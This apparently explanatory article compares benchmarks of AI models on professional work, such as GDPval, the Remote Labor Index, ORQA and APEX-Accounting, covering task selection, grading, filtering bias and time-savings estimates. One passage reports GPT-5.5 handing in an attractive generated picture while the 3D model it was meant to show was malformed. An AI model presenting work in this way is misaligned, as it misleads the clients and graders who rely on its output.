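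| ORQA | Websites of regulators and professional bodies | Know-how that nobody has written down | Answer key | 62.4% correct (Claude Opus 4.6, September 2026) |
| APEX-Accounting | Accountants' tasks in invented companies | Tax, audit, requests that need a clarifying question | A model judge checks a list of criteria | 56.4% of criteria met (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The percentages in the last column measure different things, so nobody should compare them across rows.

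### Choosing the tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. From each, they picked about five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They used GPT-4o to label every task that O*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for factors such as importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

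Each occupation got at least 30 tasks, whatever its share of jobs or wages. The experts who wrote them had 14 years of experience on average, and other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The published comparisons with human work use a public subset of 220 tasks, or five per occupation, which is far too few to rate a model on any single occupation.

Mazeika and colleagues started instead from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped 21 categories because the work was physical (such as local photography), took time to show results (such as search-engine optimisation) or was hard to display in a web browser (such as back-end programming). They then advertised in the remaining 43 categories and collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers. After they made more checks and added some work from outside Upwork, the benchmark had 240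 projects in 23 of the 64 categories.

These filters mostly select projects that evaluators can grade, rather than projects that models fail, so adversarial selection probably doesn't explain the low scores at launch. But the sample isn't random, because freelancers chose which past projects to sell, for an average of $41 each. They also needed the right to share them, so confidential work for large clients is probably under-represented.

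ORQA needs no experts to write its questions. For each occupation, Krishnan and colleagues listed trusted publishers. Software extracted short passages from those publishers' documents, and a language model turned each passage into a question with six options. One question for veterinarians asks about the safe limit for anaesthetic gas in the air (2 parts per million over an hour). The team divided the questions among groups of occupations according to total wages, then capped the number from any one website or occupation.

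ORQA also has a mild adversarial filter. It drops a question if GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all answer it correctly. All three models are also in the ranking.

Some builders choose not to cover the whole economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few areas. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection suits an investor who wants to know where the newest models will be worth their price, but a labour ministry would need the fields that GDPx omits.

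### Grading finished work

A slide deck or a floor plan has no answer key, so GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare the model's work with a professional's.

In GDPval, graders from the task's occupation see the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and rank them. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the automated grader a full substitute for expert graders.

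In the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work on a project as at least equal to the freelancer's. They agreed 94.4% of the time at launch, but this is hard to compare with 71% because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each rejected a random 97% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as models' work gets more complex. Evaluators spent only 11 minutes on a typical decision, while half of the projects had taken a freelancer more than 11.5 hours.

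The Remote Labor Index's builders also tried replacing people with a model judge, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the result. They adjusted the judge until it matched the human acceptance rate for four earlier models, about 3%, then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
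| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it could help a developer compare versions of a model, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how much work a model can do. In one architecture project, for example, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

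APEX-Accounting avoids much of this difficulty by splitting each task into about 14 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer states a particular total. A model judge, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, matched the majority of three experts on 97.1% of 1,687 criteria. Small factual criteria are easier to grade than whole pieces of work, but the share of criteria met is harder to interpret.

### Very different scores for the same models

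GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both appeared in October 2025, use real professional work, and tested GPT-5. GPT-5's win rate against human experts on GDPval was 39%, while evaluators accepted 1.7% of its freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. They describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, whereas freelance projects include a lot of design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Each percentage measures GPT-5's performance on one set of tasks, not on professional work in general.

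Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The figures for late 2026 come from the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the project counts follow from the percentages:

| Published | Model | Share accepted | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
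| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Claude Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be noise, since the interval around its score is about ±6 points. The scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, which isn't evidence that one model is better.

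Some of the jump from the earlier record of 4.2% probably came from the test set-up as well as from better models. For the mid-2026 tests, the builders gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until it improved. They allowed $150 per project for Claude Fable 5 and $50 for the others. The builders say the critic improves results in practice. Using this set-up isn't a flaw if an employer would use a similar one, but it makes the trend a poor measure of the models alone.

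The benchmark's projects also stay fixed while the market changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. If clients now do the easiest jobs themselves with AI, the projects they still post may be harder than those in the benchmark.

Much of the score on ORQA, as on JFinBench, depends on recalling details that a worker could look up. Without web access, Claude Opus 4.6 got 62.4% right, GPT-5.4 60.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.7%, where guessing would give about 17%. With a search tool, the leading models scored 78% to 80%. One question asks how the airline GoJet pays flight attendants for boarding when passengers have to get off a delayed flight and board again. Models usually failed it from memory but found the answer in the union contract when they could search.

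The leading models scored 78% to 80% on healthcare practitioners' questions but only 36% to 43% on office and administrative support. Health regulators publish many clear rules that suit this kind of question, while much of what an office administrator needs to know is specific to the office, so the gap does not show that the models are better at medicine than at office work. Krishnan and colleagues say that a correct answer shows agreement with a source, not that the model would make the right decision on the job.

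### How APEX-Accounting became hard

APEX-Accounting, which Mercor built with the financial software company Ramp, gives up coverage to get discrimination. For each invented company, or "world", the team created a set of accounts, invoices and spreadsheets as they stood at the end of a month. Accountants then wrote tasks in four categories: reconciling records, entering transactions, explaining differences from a budget, and preparing schedules and accruals (costs that a company owes but hasn't yet paid).

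This produced 599 candidate tasks. According to Benchek and colleagues, leading models scored consistently high on them, which left little room to tell the models apart. The team therefore filtered the pool:

1. They considered only companies with at least 16 approved tasks.
2. They tested three filtering models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro.
3. For each company, they averaged the three models' scores on its 16 hardest tasks.
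4. They kept the 11 companies with the lowest averages. The hardest ten became the 160-task benchmark, and ten tasks from the eleventh became a public practice set.

So the filter chose the hardest companies and, apparently, the hardest tasks within them. It separated models very well. Of the 36 pairs among the nine ranked models, 34 differed by a statistically significant amount, even though the benchmark has only 160 tasks.

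The builders also checked quality after filtering, when wrong answer keys are most likely to have accumulated. Independent experts solved 20 of the remaining tasks without seeing the reference answers and disagreed with only one of them. With a sample that small, the true share of faulty tasks could be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%.

#### What the 56.4% means

Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the grading criteria on the final tasks. This score is not a reliable estimate of the share of ordinary accounting the model can do, because there are reasons it could be either too high or too low.

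The filter makes the score too low. Suppose that Claude Fable 5 would meet 90% of the criteria on the 439 candidate tasks that the builders didn't keep. Its average over all 599 would then be

$$\frac{160 \times 56.4 + 439 \times 90}{599} \approx 81\%$$

The 90% figure is hypothetical, but any score above 56.4% on the discarded tasks would raise the average, and the builders discarded those tasks because models did well on them. Publishing the models' scores on the full pool would show the actual average.

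Partial credit can make an answer look more useful than it is. An accountant's reconciliation is of little use if it misses the main error, even if most of the smaller figures are right. In one public example, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 met 11 of 24 criteria but missed the $23,500 in misclassified legal fees that the task was about. Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 9.5% of tasks in a single attempt. On 58% of the tasks, none of the nine models produced a fully correct answer in eight attempts each.

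Even the pool of 599 wasn't a sample of ordinary accounting. The builders planted contradictions in each company's files and designed tasks around them. Real accounts have mistakes too, but nobody has shown that they have as many. The tasks also leave out tax, auditing, accounts in several currencies and reports for outsiders. To estimate how much of its work a model could handle, an accounting firm would need scores on those kinds of work and on the easy tasks that fill much of the month.

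#### Filtering models on the leaderboard

Two of the three filtering models, or nearly identical versions of them, are also in the ranking, along with successors from two of the same families:

| Model | Link to the filter | 160 tasks | 10 public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Successor of Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.4% | 67.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | None | 52.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Successor of GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 62.3% |
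| Claude Opus 4.8 | Filtering model | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | None | 42.7% | 44.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | None | 40.8% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | None | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Filtering model (preview version) | 32.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | None | 24.4% | 27.6% |

Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have lowered these families' scores, but they don't think it determined the ranking. They point out that they averaged over three models from different developers, and that successors of two filtering models still came first and third.

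That reply shows only that any handicap was too small to keep Claude Fable 5 from first place. The gaps between scores could still be unfair. Muse Spark 1.1 had no relative among the filtering models and leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only about one point, so even a small handicap could have put them in the wrong order.

Results on the public tasks suggest that the handicap is real. These tasks come from the company that only just made the cut, so the filter was slightly looser for them. On average, models from the filtering families scored about 10 points higher on the public tasks than on the main benchmark, while the others scored about 3 points higher. Muse Spark 1.1 didn't improve at all and fell from second place to fourth. The evidence is weak because ten tasks from one law firm leave an interval of roughly ±15 points around each score, and Grok 4.5 also gained 10 points.

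#### Mercor's interests

Mercor sells evaluation data, so it benefits when developers believe that existing tests are too easy or miss important work. It also publishes research that supports this belief. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts only 208 of 923 occupations as covered by the benchmarks in its index. The company has close contact with at least one developer whose models it ranks. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the company tested the model before launch.

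None of this makes the results wrong, and the paper explains the filter in enough detail for readers to see the problem. But the 160 tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but leaves outsiders able to inspect only the ten public tasks.

### What self-contained tasks leave out

To grade many models fairly, benchmark builders give each one the same request and files and wait for a finished answer, but much professional work doesn't fit that format.

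Real requests are often vague. A manager may ask for "the usual report" and expect the employee to know which figures to use. GDPval's prompts normally supply the full context, so Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on versions 42% as long, which left out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

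Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the model should have refused or asked for clarification, because there were few of them and a person would have had to reply to the model. They admit that staff accountants constantly have to judge when to ask and when to proceed on an assumption. A model loses no points on the remaining tasks by always guessing instead of asking.

These benchmarks also leave out work with other people, for a similar reason. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and project management, and GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people. Mazeika and colleagues warn that even a model with a perfect score might do worse than people on the excluded work.

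The effect of task length is less clear. Models did best on GDPval tasks that take an expert under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall with the time a project had taken a person. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but could finish coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Length therefore seems to predict difficulty poorly when the work is varied enough.

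Even a long project differs from an ongoing job. A staff accountant closes the same company's books every month and has to deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. APEX-Accounting freezes each company at one month's end, so a shortcut that would cause trouble the next month doesn't lower the model's score unless a criterion happens to cover it.

Average scores also treat all failures alike, so a model that makes a few catastrophic errors can have the same win rate as one that makes only harmless ones. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, and the experts most often judged it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers errors like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

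Reliability also matters, because an employer who has to check every answer saves much less time than one who can trust most of them. The most consistent model on APEX-Accounting, GPT-5.6 Sol, got everything right in all eight attempts on only 2.6% of tasks.

### Do these benchmarks rank models alike?

Krishnan and colleagues compared ORQA's ranking of models with those from GDPval and GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis. On the five models that both ORQA and GDPval had tested, the rank correlation was 0.90, so only two neighbouring models swapped places. Five models in random order would match that well about 4% of the time. The correlation with GDPval-AA was 0.92 across eleven models.

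Multiple-choice questions about regulations rank models much as long office tasks do. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to the leaders of early 2026, though, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easy to get. A multiple-choice test can probably identify which models are generally stronger, but not which of two close rivals is better at office work.

Anthropic's results table for Claude Fable 5.2 allows a comparison among stronger models. AutomationBench tests business workflows, and AA-Briefcase tests knowledge work in two ways, by the share of criteria met and by an Elo rating:

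| Model | Remote Labor Index | AutomationBench | AA-Briefcase, criteria | AA-Briefcase, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 51.4% | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 42.5% | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 41.4% | 52.0% | 1569 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 31.4% | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | No score | 53.9% | 61.8% | 1611 |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first or second in every column, but the order below it varies more. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 10 points on AutomationBench and trails it by more than 9 on AA-Briefcase. Different models lead the two AA-Briefcase columns, so the order can depend on how people or models grade the work as well as on the tasks. Anthropic chose which benchmarks to include, and other tests might favour its rivals. On GDPx, for example, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it weak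 at software engineering.

The budget can change a ranking too. When Benchek and colleagues allowed only $1 per task on APEX-Accounting, Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% of the criteria and Claude Fable 5 met 11.8%, largely because Claude Fable 5 was more expensive and reached the limit before it finished. With a limit of $50, Claude Fable 5 led by less than 4 points, but it cost an average of $32.36 per task, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark 1.1. A firm with thousands of routine tasks might sensibly choose Muse Spark 1.1 despite its lower score.

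### From a score to usefulness at work

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a GDPval win rate could save. They assumed that an expert asks the model for a piece of work, reviews it and redoes the whole task if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the review time, $w$ is the model's win rate and $H$ is the time the expert would need alone. On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced the work 90 times faster than the expert, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times faster.

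With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would take about an hour longer than working alone. A model has to win about 28% of the time before using it saves any time. The level of a score therefore matters to an employer, because GPT-4o could be the best model on a list and still slow the expert down.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes that experts redo everything that loses to a human's version, although they could often use or repair it, and that they notice every serious mistake. By the same calculation, using GPT-5 saves about $54 per task. If about 2% of its work contains a catastrophic error and reviewers miss a tenth of those, one error gets through in every 500 tasks. An average loss of $27,000 per error would then cancel the savings. The miss rate is invented, but the example shows how much the savings can depend on how often reviewers miss serious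 errors, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

Epoch AI has tested models more directly on its own staff's recurring work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) held the models to the standards they apply to colleagues. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading criteria. They completed only 18% and 21% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, which gives no credit for partly finished work.

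A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A model can therefore lead that index without being able to replace a member of staff, even at a research organisation whose work is mostly digital. One employer's tasks can't show how often this happens elsewhere, and a model can be very useful without meeting that standard.

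Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and work. Builders often set the difficulty to measure progress over earlier models rather than to compare models with people, as in APEX-Accounting. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the tests.

These studies compare models' output with a standard, but they don't measure what happens when people use the models in their jobs. A stronger test would randomly assign different models to workers for several weeks, then record the hours spent, the corrections made and any errors that surfaced later. With enough models in the trial, researchers could check whether models with higher benchmark scores save more time, and whether this holds for accountants as well as designers.
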